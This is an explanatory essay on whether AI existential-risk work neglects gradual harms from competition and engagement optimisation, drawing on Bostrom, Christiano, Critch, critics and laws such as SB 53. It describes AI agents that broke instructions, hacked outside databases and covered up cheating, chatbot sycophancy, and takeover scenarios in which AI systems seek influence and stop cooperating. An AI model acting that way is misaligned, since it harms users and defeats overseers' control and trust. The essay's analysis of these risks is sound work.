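# Does discussion of existential risk from AI give too little weight to gradual harms from economic and attention incentives?

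## The complaint and the four claims it can make

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies think advanced AI poses such a risk, mostly because a system much more capable than people could pursue goals its makers never intended. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders and researchers signed it.

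Critics say that warnings about existential risk from AI neglect slower damage. Firms compete for profit and for people's time, AI speeds up that competition, and the result may be lonelier users, weaker newspapers or worse jobs, even if no AI system goes rogue. Defenders of existential-risk research answer that the field already covers such damage, or that the damage matters mainly because it can lead to something worse. The critics make several different claims, and some can be right while others are wrong.

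### Existential risk and gradual harm

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counts a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This excludes anything humanity could recover from. Bostrom calls a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, "endurable", though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable or minor. His *Existential Risk* (2013) keeps the two-part structure but refers to "premature" extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the word is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually finish humanity if nothing else does, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

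Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* brought the subject to a wide readership, gives a similar definition but specifies that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that adds up to something bad (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). For him, a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history.

The severity and permanence of the end state are separate from how fast the world reaches it. Bostrom's definitions specify only the end state, so a century of slow decline that ended in permanent stagnation would satisfy them. Ord's wording seems to require a decisive moment as well. On a loose reading, even a slow decline has such a moment, the point after which recovery is impossible, whether or not anybody notices it. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reads him more strictly, as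 typical of a field that pictures abrupt, large-scale events. The field's best-known thought experiment fits the strict reading. In it, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. Kasirzadeh calls existential risk from such events "decisive risk" and uses "accumulative risk" for existential risk from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes unrecoverable collapse.

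Gradual harm is damage to people or institutions that builds up over years through many small changes, with no single disaster. The headings of *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) list several candidates: users losing control over their own choices, skills fading as people rely on AI, less human company, and economic costs that fall on marginalised populations.

The public argument contains two confusions. The first is between gradual harm and present harm. If police arrest the wrong man because of a faulty face-recognition match, the harm is present but sudden. People slowly losing the ability to write a letter unaided is a gradual harm, and most of it may occur in the 2030s. A funder who moved money from extinction research to work on face-recognition errors would please many of the critics but do almost nothing about economic or attention incentives.

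The other confusion is treating "gradual" and "existential" as opposites. Under Bostrom's definition, a gradual harm is an existential risk if it ends in a permanent and drastic loss, but not if people can reverse it, however large it is. How much of the slow damage would end in such a loss is a difficult factual question.

### How competition leads firms to harm that none of them wants

A competitive incentive is pressure on a firm or state to do something that harms others because it would otherwise lose to a rival that does. In an invented example, two firms, A and B, each run a free app funded by advertising, and each earns 10 a year. Each can choose a restrained product, which lets people finish and leave, or an attention-maximising one, which uses autoplay, alerts and other features to keep them there. The maximising design costs 4 a year in engineering, moderation and lawsuits. If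 only one firm maximises, it also gains users from its rival whose time is worth 8. If both do, neither gains users from the other, and each still pays the 4.

| | B restrained | B maximising |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A maximising** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 14 by maximising and 10 by holding back. If B maximises, A earns 6 by maximising and 2 by holding back. A therefore does better by maximising whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both maximise and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, if the maximising design costs *c* and takes *g* from a restrained rival, each firm does better by maximising whenever *g* is larger than *c*, and the two firms together then lose 2*c*.

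The sums so far leave out users. Suppose each maximising product does its users 5 worth of damage in lost sleep and bad information. Everyone together is then 20 better off if both firms show restraint, but only 2 better off if both maximise, since the 10 in harm to users must be subtracted from 12. Neither firm has any reason to take that harm into account.

A remedy has to make restraint the better choice for each firm, and in this example a fine of more than 4 on the maximising design would do that. Both firms should welcome the fine, since it takes them back to 10. But they would have no interest in mutual restraint if the maximising design also drew new time, worth 6 a year to each firm, out of people's sleep and friendships. Both would then earn 12 when both maximise, which is more than the 10 they would get from restraint. Competition would no longer be the main cause of the problem,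 because a monopolist would maximise too. Since only the users would lose, nobody inside the industry would have a motive to stop it, and any remedy would have to come from outside.

Real markets are more complicated than the table. Firms compete repeatedly and can sometimes sustain restraint if each can see what the other is doing. Users can leave, and a company that sells subscriptions to employers gains little from long sessions. The table shows that serious harm doesn't require malice or stupidity, but it doesn't measure how much harm there is.

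People who fear extinction describe the same mechanism, but with companies competing for a different prize. A September 2026 post in Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, compares the AI industry to a Manhattan Project handed to private companies, with a trillion dollars for whoever builds the bomb first and no safety rules, so speed matters most. Savage Minds' *The AI Delusion* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". It would therefore be odd to accuse existential-risk researchers of overlooking competitive incentives. The more serious accusation is that they care about one product of those incentives, a dangerous superintelligence, and neglect the rest.

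### Engagement optimisation

Engagement optimisation means tuning a product to increase measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. In practice, a firm picks a metric to raise, shows two versions of the product to two groups of users, keeps the version that scores higher, and repeats the process. For example, a chatbot company might give one group answers alone and the other group answers followed by a question that invites more conversation. If the second group sends more messages, the company adds the question for everyone.

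Engagement optimisation can harm people without any engineer intending it. The routine keeps any change that raises the number, and both better answers and more flattering answers may raise it. A change that adds one per cent to time spent will pass unnoticed, but fifty such changes in a row add about 64 per cent. This makes engagement optimisation a natural source of gradual harm, since there is no particular day on which the product became bad for people.

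The method developed with social media, and several writers expect AI companies to adopt it. Project Syndicate's *AI Will Supercharge Surveillance Capitalism* argues that the industry is about to copy a business model built on personal data and psychological manipulation. Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* attributes the link to revenue, because time on the platform yields data that companies can turn into money. It also cites Anthropic researchers for the finding that users prefer sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and that sycophancy drives engagement. Both are opinion pieces that argue for regulation, and neither establishes how far AI companies tune their products for time spent. A chatbot session uses much more computing power than scrolling through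 a feed, so a company that relies on flat-rate subscriptions may prefer shorter visits, though advertising would change that incentive.

AI strengthens engagement optimisation because it removes a limit on supply. A feed could only choose among posts that people had already written, whereas a language model can generate a reply for one reader, use a record of what kept that reader talking before, and vary its tone. Competitive incentives grow stronger too. When a machine can do part of a job cheaply, an employer who would rather keep the staff has to compete with a rival who would not. A firm also gives up more by waiting when the expected reward for getting ahead is larger.

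### The complaint in 2023

The fullest early statement of the complaint came from Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who both think the extinction scenario is false. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that the real threat of AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography rather than "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity." They describe employers who lay off people in stable jobs and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. They also argue that AI companies like the talk of apocalypse because it points regulators at imaginary scenarios and away from what the companies are doing.

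Many of the harms Hanna and Bender list are already happening, but only some are gradual. The rehired workers are a clear example of harm from economic incentives, and so is what they call a synthetic text spill. As machine-written text accumulates in the public record, trustworthy sources become harder to find and harder to trust once found.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made the same distinction from the other side. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In a CNN interview that year, which Kasirzadeh cites, he said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on discrimination and other social harms of AI, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Defenders can take this as a statement about scale, since extinction is worse than a biased system. To critics, it sounds like a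 decision made in advance about who deserves a hearing. Hinton's remark also depends on the assumption that the harms Gebru describes will not grow, which Kasirzadeh rejects in the account of accumulative risk.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more moderate version of the complaint in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility". Their reasons are that AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and that a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, giving humans many chances to step in. They want some research on extinction to continue, but they object to the phrase "global priority" because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and the public attends to only a few things at once.

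Critics soon directed the objection at the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which centred on the most capable "frontier" models. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* granted that novel risks deserve thought but expressed disappointment at the emphasis. It pointed out that well-resourced organisations, often with ties to technology companies, already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks, and argued that whoever gets attention also gets power.

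The standard reply is that society can do both. An essay in TIME compares AI with climate change, where governments deal with air pollution and floods now and also try to prevent worse weather later. Asked by Yascha Mounk how to choose among AI's many effects, the philosopher Dan Williams similarly says that people need to think about all of them all of the time, since the economics, the politics and the information environment affect one another (Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*). That is sensible advice for a whole field, but it doesn't help a person with one grant to award, and the dispute is largely about that person's decision.

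### The revival of September 2026

A resignation put this long-running argument back on front pages in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that the figure was "not unreasonable". Common Dreams reported the first political criticism, which was directed at Congress for doing so little to regulate AI.

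A second wave of critics objected to the warning itself. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In a longer essay for Prospect, he complained that journalists had barely asked where the estimates came from. The dangers he lists include machine-made "slop", stolen intellectual property and lost jobs, but he puts first the power that an infatuated society hands to an industry less and less concerned with privacy, welfare or democracy. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that if governments regulate for "a future fantasy", people "lose sight of where the real power lies". Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, likewise treats extinction as science fiction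 and says generative AI is harming people today.

Other critics that autumn objected to the focus on extinction without claiming that the risk was imaginary. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says existential risk "deserves some attention" but holds that a fixation on it ignores the problems of existing AI, and that this suits anyone who opposes the proven ways of regulating a disruptive technology. The Talking Points Memo post goes further and says it hardly matters whether extinction is possible, because talk of it draws people into arguments about how exactly a language model would build a pathogen, and they lose sight of all the bad outcomes that fall short of extinction. People in AI like to ask each other for their P(doom), their personal probability that AI destroys humanity or causes some other catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing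 critic of the industry, would rather they thought about P(dystopia), and he has in mind above all governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power.

The two camps' complaints have to be judged differently. If Hanna, Bender and Marx are right that extinction is imaginary, then all the time spent on it is wasted, whether or not AI does any slow harm. Their complaint depends on a claim about probability, so someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent will reject it at the first step and learn nothing about gradual harm from the exchange. Grossman's complaint doesn't depend on that claim, because he can grant the risk and still ask whether it gets too much attention.

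Many people hold positions in between. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a potentially superintelligent separate species, but they still expect it to have a large impact, comparable to that of electricity. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of doom estimates and asks for specific pathways to disaster. Yet it takes seriously the 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Such events do not show that extinction is likely, but they make it harder to say, as Hanna and Bender did, that machines going rogue are pure fantasy. It is therefore safer to examine a version of the complaint that does not depend on that premise.

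### Four claims

Take away the insults and the motives, and the complaint can make four separate claims.

The definition claim is that the concept of existential risk, or of AI safety, leaves slow harms out. It can be tested by reading the definitions that researchers, funders and lawmakers use and asking whether a slow route to permanent loss would qualify. Under Bostrom's definitions it would. Ord's phrase "decisive event" makes it doubtful, and California's SB 53 mostly excludes it by tying catastrophic risk to an event with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The term "AI safety" is looser. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the idea that the field exists to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems, which would cover harm to a lonely chatbot user as clearly as a paperclip catastrophe. Such boundaries matter in practice because, according to the same paper, they affect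 which research gets priority and whose concerns enter institutional discussions. But a harm left out of a definition may still get attention elsewhere, just as floods fall outside seismology but are studied by hydrologists.

The share claim is that slow harms get too small a part of the work. Anyone testing it has to count papers, money or staff by topic, and also defend a view of what the right share would be, which the counts cannot settle. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. This counts against the view that extinction dominates the field. It does not prove that slow harms are well covered, because the other papers were mostly about engineering problems and cybersecurity, and research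 on making image classifiers more robust, for example, does not help teenagers who use their phones compulsively.

The crowding-out claim is that extinction warnings cause other harms to receive less attention, money or political effort. Stilgoe asserts this, as do Richards and colleagues. Finite budgets make the claim plausible but don't prove it, because money for extinction research might come from asteroid defence or a donor's personal spending instead of from work on other AI harms. A frightening headline might also make readers more worried about AI in general, including chatbots and jobs. Testing the claim requires a comparison with what happens when there are fewer warnings. The evidence could come from experiments that show some people an extinction story and others none, or from records of what legislators and funders did before and after the warnings became prominent.

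The last claim, the marginal one, is that one more unit of effort would do more good if it went to gradual harms. That unit might be the next researcher or the next million dollars, whatever the earlier ones achieved. The usual test compares problems by their size (scale), the effort they already receive (neglectedness) and how far more effort would help (solvability). Applying it to gradual harms requires estimating how much damage the incentives do and whether any known measure reduces it. For extinction, the test requires a probability that nobody can measure directly and some reason to think the extra work would lower it.

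Any of these claims could be true while another is false. The definition claim could be true and the share claim false if existential-risk researchers define slow harms out of their subject while thousands of economists, psychologists and competition lawyers work on them under other names. The share claim could be true and the crowding-out claim false if slow harms get little attention because they are dull and diffuse and because profitable firms lobby against action. They would then get just as little attention if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, and silencing the warnings would gain nothing. The crowding-out claim could be true and the marginal claim false if extinction warnings pull effort away from slow harms but the effort does more good in its new place. The marginal claim could also be true when the other three are false. A rule that bans autoplay for children might take so little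 effort and work so well that it is the best use of a legislator's time, even if slow harms are well defined and amply funded and extinction warnings have taken no effort away from them.

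## How much of existential-risk work deals with slow harms

The evidence on the definition and share claims is mixed. Existential-risk researchers have described slow catastrophes since 2002, but the main rules on catastrophic AI risk focus on sudden disasters, and few people seem to work full time on slow ones.

### Slow catastrophe in the early texts

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, the paper that gave the field its definition, includes slow loss as one of its four groups of existential disaster. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a stage with far greater abilities than ours. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

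Competition drives the main kind of whimper. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans do. Some would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no economic return, which Bostrom calls hobbies. Others would put everything into growth and outcompete the hobbyists. He points out that being outcompeted could mean either that the hobbyists grow richer while their share of all resources shrinks, or that they lose what they have and die out.

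Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while their rivals' grows by 3. After a century the hobbyists own about 27 per cent of the total. After five centuries they own less than 1 per cent, although their own wealth has grown about 20,000-fold. If everybody's property is safe, the hobbyists lose only their share of the total, and Bostrom is unsure whether that would count as a whimper. It depends on how much potential is lost when nearly everything belongs to minds that do nothing we would value. If property isn't safe, the rivals can take what the hobbyists have, and the hobbyists may go extinct.

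Taxing the non-hobbyists would help, but a society that did so would lose ground to one that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only way out may be a "singleton", meaning one independent decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He thought choices made soon might settle whether the process ever starts, and he wanted long-term strategy to take it seriously. He also warned of a "good-story bias", in which people judge future disasters partly by the films they have seen and so underrate the boring ones. Critics now make much the same complaint about existential-risk work.

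However, Bostrom's "whimper" is very different from harms like lonely users and weaker newspapers. It involves digital minds and possibly a race to colonise space, so it gave readers in 2002 little reason to study advertising.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the idea to ordinary institutions in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He uses Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, to mean the kind of trap that caught the two invented app firms. He finds the pattern in arms races, sweatshops and science, where a researcher who adopts stricter statistics gets duller results than her rivals.

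Alexander also asks why the world isn't already much worse, and his answer matters more for AI than his examples do. He describes four restraints. Sometimes there are resources to spare. Cruelty has physical limits, since starved workers produce little. Companies have to please customers and workers, and politicians have to please voters. And people can coordinate, usually through governments. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to keep its quality up for American buyers and its wages high enough to attract pickers. But competition stops protecting the buyers if the owner finds a toxic pesticide they don't know about, and it stops protecting the pickers if somebody invents a robot that picks coffee. Alexander thinks technology will weaken every restraint except coordination.

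*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this is too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and niceness could win even if they were 95 per cent selfish. Recent changes in science give this some support, since scientists have tightened their statistical standards although each had reasons not to. But a little goodwill works best where people can see what their colleagues are doing and shame the ones who cheat, and it does much less in a market where a single ruthless firm can take most of the customers.

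*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) added machine learning to the account. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the usual picture of a malicious system seizing power was probably wrong, and he called the first half of his alternative "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test a hundred messages to find the one that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test will help Bob work out whether Alice would make the country better. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can try a vast number of strategies, but only against a measurable goal.

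Christiano then describes how this gap affects several institutions. Companies keep raising profits, but increasingly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces keep reducing complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Then the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct by reasoning about it, and correction has to rely on trial and error towards some other measurable target. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so educated people sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something is. Engagement optimisation fits the first step very well, because time spent is easy to measure, unlike a user's long-term good.

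The second half of the essay describes a sudden catastrophe. Some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and during a war or a natural disaster they stop cooperating, after which humans can't recover. Christiano expects the slow process to create the conditions for the sudden one. He presents both as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if researchers don't learn to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Someone persuaded by the essay might therefore continue technical alignment work without ever studying competition between firms.

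Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, resisted that step in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes a "production web" that begins when companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies that refuse fall behind. Mostly automated firms begin to trade with one another, and after some years they need no human workers. They sell people wonderful things at very low prices, so regulators have no case against them under American competition law, which focuses on harm to consumers. By the time everyone sees that these companies aren't pursuing human welfare, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

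Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the companies abandon the banks for digital currencies or the banks automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure will push some other company to take any step that the first one declines, so fixing one AI system or shutting one company wouldn't be enough. Critch wants researchers to make individual systems safe and somebody to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what that level would be.

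One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fast, trade just as aggressively and still pay them the profits. If so, the trouble in the story comes from software with the wrong goals, as Christiano thought, and alignment research is the remedy. The objection is partly right, but those profits would help only people who own shares or whose government can tax shareholders.

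In 2020, the documentary *The Social Dilemma* prompted someone to ask whether social media algorithms were an existential risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. They worried most about disinformation, which the film claimed spreads six times faster than the truth, because they thought a democracy whose citizens can't agree on facts can't reach consensus on anything else. A year earlier, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had proposed work on recommender systems as a priority for the effective altruism movement.

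A sceptic replied that many of social media's effects were terrible but didn't threaten existential catastrophe. He could imagine such a catastrophe only if surveillance through mass data collection helped somebody set up a permanent global tyranny. Another participant cited research suggesting that people had exaggerated the dangers of fake news and echo chambers.

One participant applied the movement's own fear of powerful systems that maximise the wrong thing to recommender systems. He argued that these were the most sophisticated maximisers then in use, with far more money and computing power behind them than GPT-3, the leading language model of the day. He also called them an existential risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, because they draw billions of people's attention away from the most serious problems. The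 risk-factor argument is stronger. A system can be very good at choosing videos and have no means of hurting anyone except through the videos, but a society that can't concentrate is plausibly worse at handling a pandemic or an arms race. In 2020, though, this was only a suggestion, and nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how much recommender systems raised the risk.

Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the contrast between sudden and cumulative risk, but she does not claim that everyone ignored the cumulative kind. She names several recent authors, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, who write about AI and existential risk without endorsing the sudden view. Even Ord, her main example of that view, contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change, where the danger comes from the combined small effects of everyone's choices. Kasirzadeh claims that the sudden view came first and is still the one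 most people have in mind, and that philosophers had not properly defended the alternative.

These texts don't support the definition claim for slow routes to permanent loss, but they support it better for slow harm in general. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that disasters which cause mass suffering but not extinction count as less important. That criticism overlooks the second half of his definition, but most of what the critics list, such as a generation of lonelier teenagers, may well be reversible and so fall outside the definition anyway. Bostrom left such harm out on purpose, and he was entitled to, because his paper was on a different subject. The exclusion becomes a problem only if people treat his definition as a list of everything about AI that deserves public effort.

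### What laws and company policies count

Courts can't apply a phrase like "permanent loss of humanity's potential," so legislators have defined catastrophic risk by harms that can be counted. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers the developers of the most capable models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in certain ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 uses the same casualty and damage figures.

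The words "single incident" exclude most gradual harm, however large it becomes. Suppose a companion chatbot has 20 million users and raises their yearly risk of suicide by one in 100,000. That is 200 extra deaths a year, four times the threshold, but they would happen separately and in different places. No coroner could tell which suicides the chatbot had caused, and the effect would be visible only in statistical comparisons of large groups.

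Lost wages fail the test for another reason. If a million workers each lose $2,000 a year because their employers can threaten to replace them, they lose $2 billion a year in total, but a lower wage isn't damage to property. A town whose newspaper closes after readers turn to chatbot summaries has suffered neither casualties nor property damage, even if nobody now reports on the council. Fading skills might eventually lead to an incident, when a hospital's software fails and its doctors can no longer manage without it, but investigators would mention the ten years of lost practice only as background. Gradual disempowerment, the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them, could happen from start to finish without a single event that met the test.

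It makes sense to write a law this way because a company can't report, and a court can't punish, a harm that has no date and no identifiable victim. One statute also doesn't have to cover every harm. California addressed lonely users separately in SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks.

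The bills before Congress in September 2026 also leaned towards sudden harms. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, from the Florida public radio station WLRN, describes the main ones. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A harm that takes twenty years is rarely imminent, so the secretary could act on it only too late or not at all. Another bill would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down, and a third would have a federal agency write guidelines for detecting and controlling AI agents.

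The exception may be a Senate bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar first introduced in 2023 and were then revising. Drafts would reportedly make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, and a court might interpret that to include slow harms. But WLRN chose its bills because they responded to the doomsday warnings, so we can't tell from its list what share of all AI legislation deals with sudden disasters.

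European rules are broader. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk can be a foreseeable negative effect on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it needn't come from one incident. Companies can show they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to the attention economy. It would probably include a chatbot that shifted millions of people's political beliefs, but probably not one that kept a lonely man talking for an extra hour each night. Under the code, companies should also look for risks beyond these four.

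The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the broadest list. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it covers effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically when they rely on AI. The report has no legal force. Across these documents, those with less legal force tend to list more slow harms, as one would expect if slow harms are easy to describe but hard to legislate against.

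The AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

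The method behind these frameworks explains much of what they omit. A company tests a model before release to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a test could not show that a product will make people lonelier over five years, because that depends on the design of the app, how the company makes money, how many people use it, and what they give up to do so. A safety team could approve a model in good faith, and the product team could make the product harmful months later by adding advertising.

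### Counting people and money

Rules show what governments are prepared to punish, but not how much work people do on a problem. The existing counts of staff and funding are rough.

In a widely used 2022 estimate, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, put the number of people working directly on catastrophic risk from AI at about 400, with a likely range from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated about 1,100 full-time staff, some 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar jobs. He counted by organisation and included the safety teams at AI companies. Neither estimate separates work on sudden routes to catastrophe from work on slow ones, so a person who tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology counts the same as a person who thinks about the production web. Spending is even harder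 to estimate. The 80,000 Hours figure of about $50 million a year dates from 2020 and is a poor guide to current spending.

There is hardly any data on how much work goes into gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' problem profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, is labelled "exploratory" and gives neither a headcount nor a budget. It names four organisations where someone might do relevant research: Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities, Coefficient Giving and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, whose members led the paper that gave the problem its name. Adding up their staff would give far too high a figure, since all four work on other subjects and Coefficient Giving is mainly a funder (and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours). There may be a few dozen full-time researchers on the problem, but that is a guess based on the length of the list.

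The people who work on present harms are hard to count because they are spread across consumer agencies, trade unions, university psychology departments, newspapers, child-protection charities and the platforms' own moderation teams, and most of them would never say that they work on AI risk. A labour economist who has studied automation for thirty years belongs in the total, but it is hard to say whether a social worker who spends one afternoon a week on children's phone use does too. Any figure depends almost entirely on whom one counts.

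Good counts of work on slow harms are scarce, so people often count mentions instead, though a mention can involve little or no work on the problem. For example, a defender of the field might cite the dozens of later posts that link to Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* as clear evidence that the field takes slow catastrophe seriously. Many of the linking posts are serious discussions of AI risk, but they also include fundraising appeals, a welcome page, course syllabuses and the voting results for the best posts of the year. A syllabus that assigns the essay for one week doesn't show that anyone has worked on the problem, and it takes little effort to mention competitive pressure in the introduction to a paper on something else.

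Critch made a version of this point from inside the field. He listed plenty of earlier writing on slow or structural risk, including a 2016 paper on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety and an essay by Alexander on an economy that runs without people. Yet he found that almost none of the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk from AI thought the same way about processes like the production web, and vice versa. He thought that most of the field's attention to such processes came from the humanities and social sciences, and that very little of it reached the people who build AI systems. This is one researcher's impression from 2021, without figures, but it is the best evidence in these texts for the claim about how much of the field's work deals with slow harms, and it comes from someone who takes extinction very seriously.

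Critch's remark also helps critics avoid mistaking how one community divides its effort for how society does. He described the second group as large and expanding, because many AI researchers outside the existential-risk community study how groups of artificial agents form alliances or ruin a shared resource, though they don't call it existential safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people work on existential risk from AI, 20 of them on slow harms and 980 on sudden ones. Slow harms then get 2 per cent of that community, which looks like neglect. If 50,000 people elsewhere work on jobs, media, competition and children's use of technology, society has 50,020 people on slow harms and still 980 on sudden ones. Slow harms then get 98 per cent of the total, and sudden harms appear to be the neglected ones.

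But the larger total is also misleading, because the 50,000 people work on a different question from the 20. An economist who studies how automation affects wages is asking about pay over the next ten years, not whether voters will still control their governments once the state no longer needs their work or their taxes. Whole professions already work on lonely users and falling wages, even if they lack the money or the power to do much. Very few people, inside or outside the existential-risk community, work on the slow routes to permanent loss. The claim that slow harms get too small a share of the work is therefore much more convincing for gradual disempowerment than for the harms that most of the critics talk about.

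A small headcount doesn't prove that more people should work on the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on gradual disempowerment, but for now mostly to find out whether the danger is real and whether anything would help. It lists reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people solve the problem, the loss of influence might fall short of a catastrophe, or there might be no good solutions. If there are no good solutions, funding twice as many researchers would mainly produce more papers describing the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests that people trained in history, economics, sociology and political science may be especially useful for this research, alongside those who know machine learning.

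## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

People on both sides of the debate over whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms have mostly asserted their answer without checking it. The evidence is mainly against the idea that the warnings have this effect, but it covers what ordinary readers worry about better than how legislators and foundations spend their time and money.

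### How crowding out could work

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. It predicts that someone who reads that AI could kill everyone will become less worried about biased hiring software. Even if people stay just as worried about present harms, those harms could get less attention, because a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of afternoons. Bills on present harms could then get fewer hearings once bills on catastrophic risk arrived. Similarly, a foundation with a fixed budget for AI might cut its grants to groups that fight discrimination when it began to fund extinction research.

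Companies could also deliberately use extinction warnings to draw attention away from present harms. A rule against flattering chatbots may lose a firm customers this year, while a rule about systems nobody has built would not yet hurt its business. A firm that reasoned this way would emphasize the distant danger, accept rules about it and oppose rules on current products.

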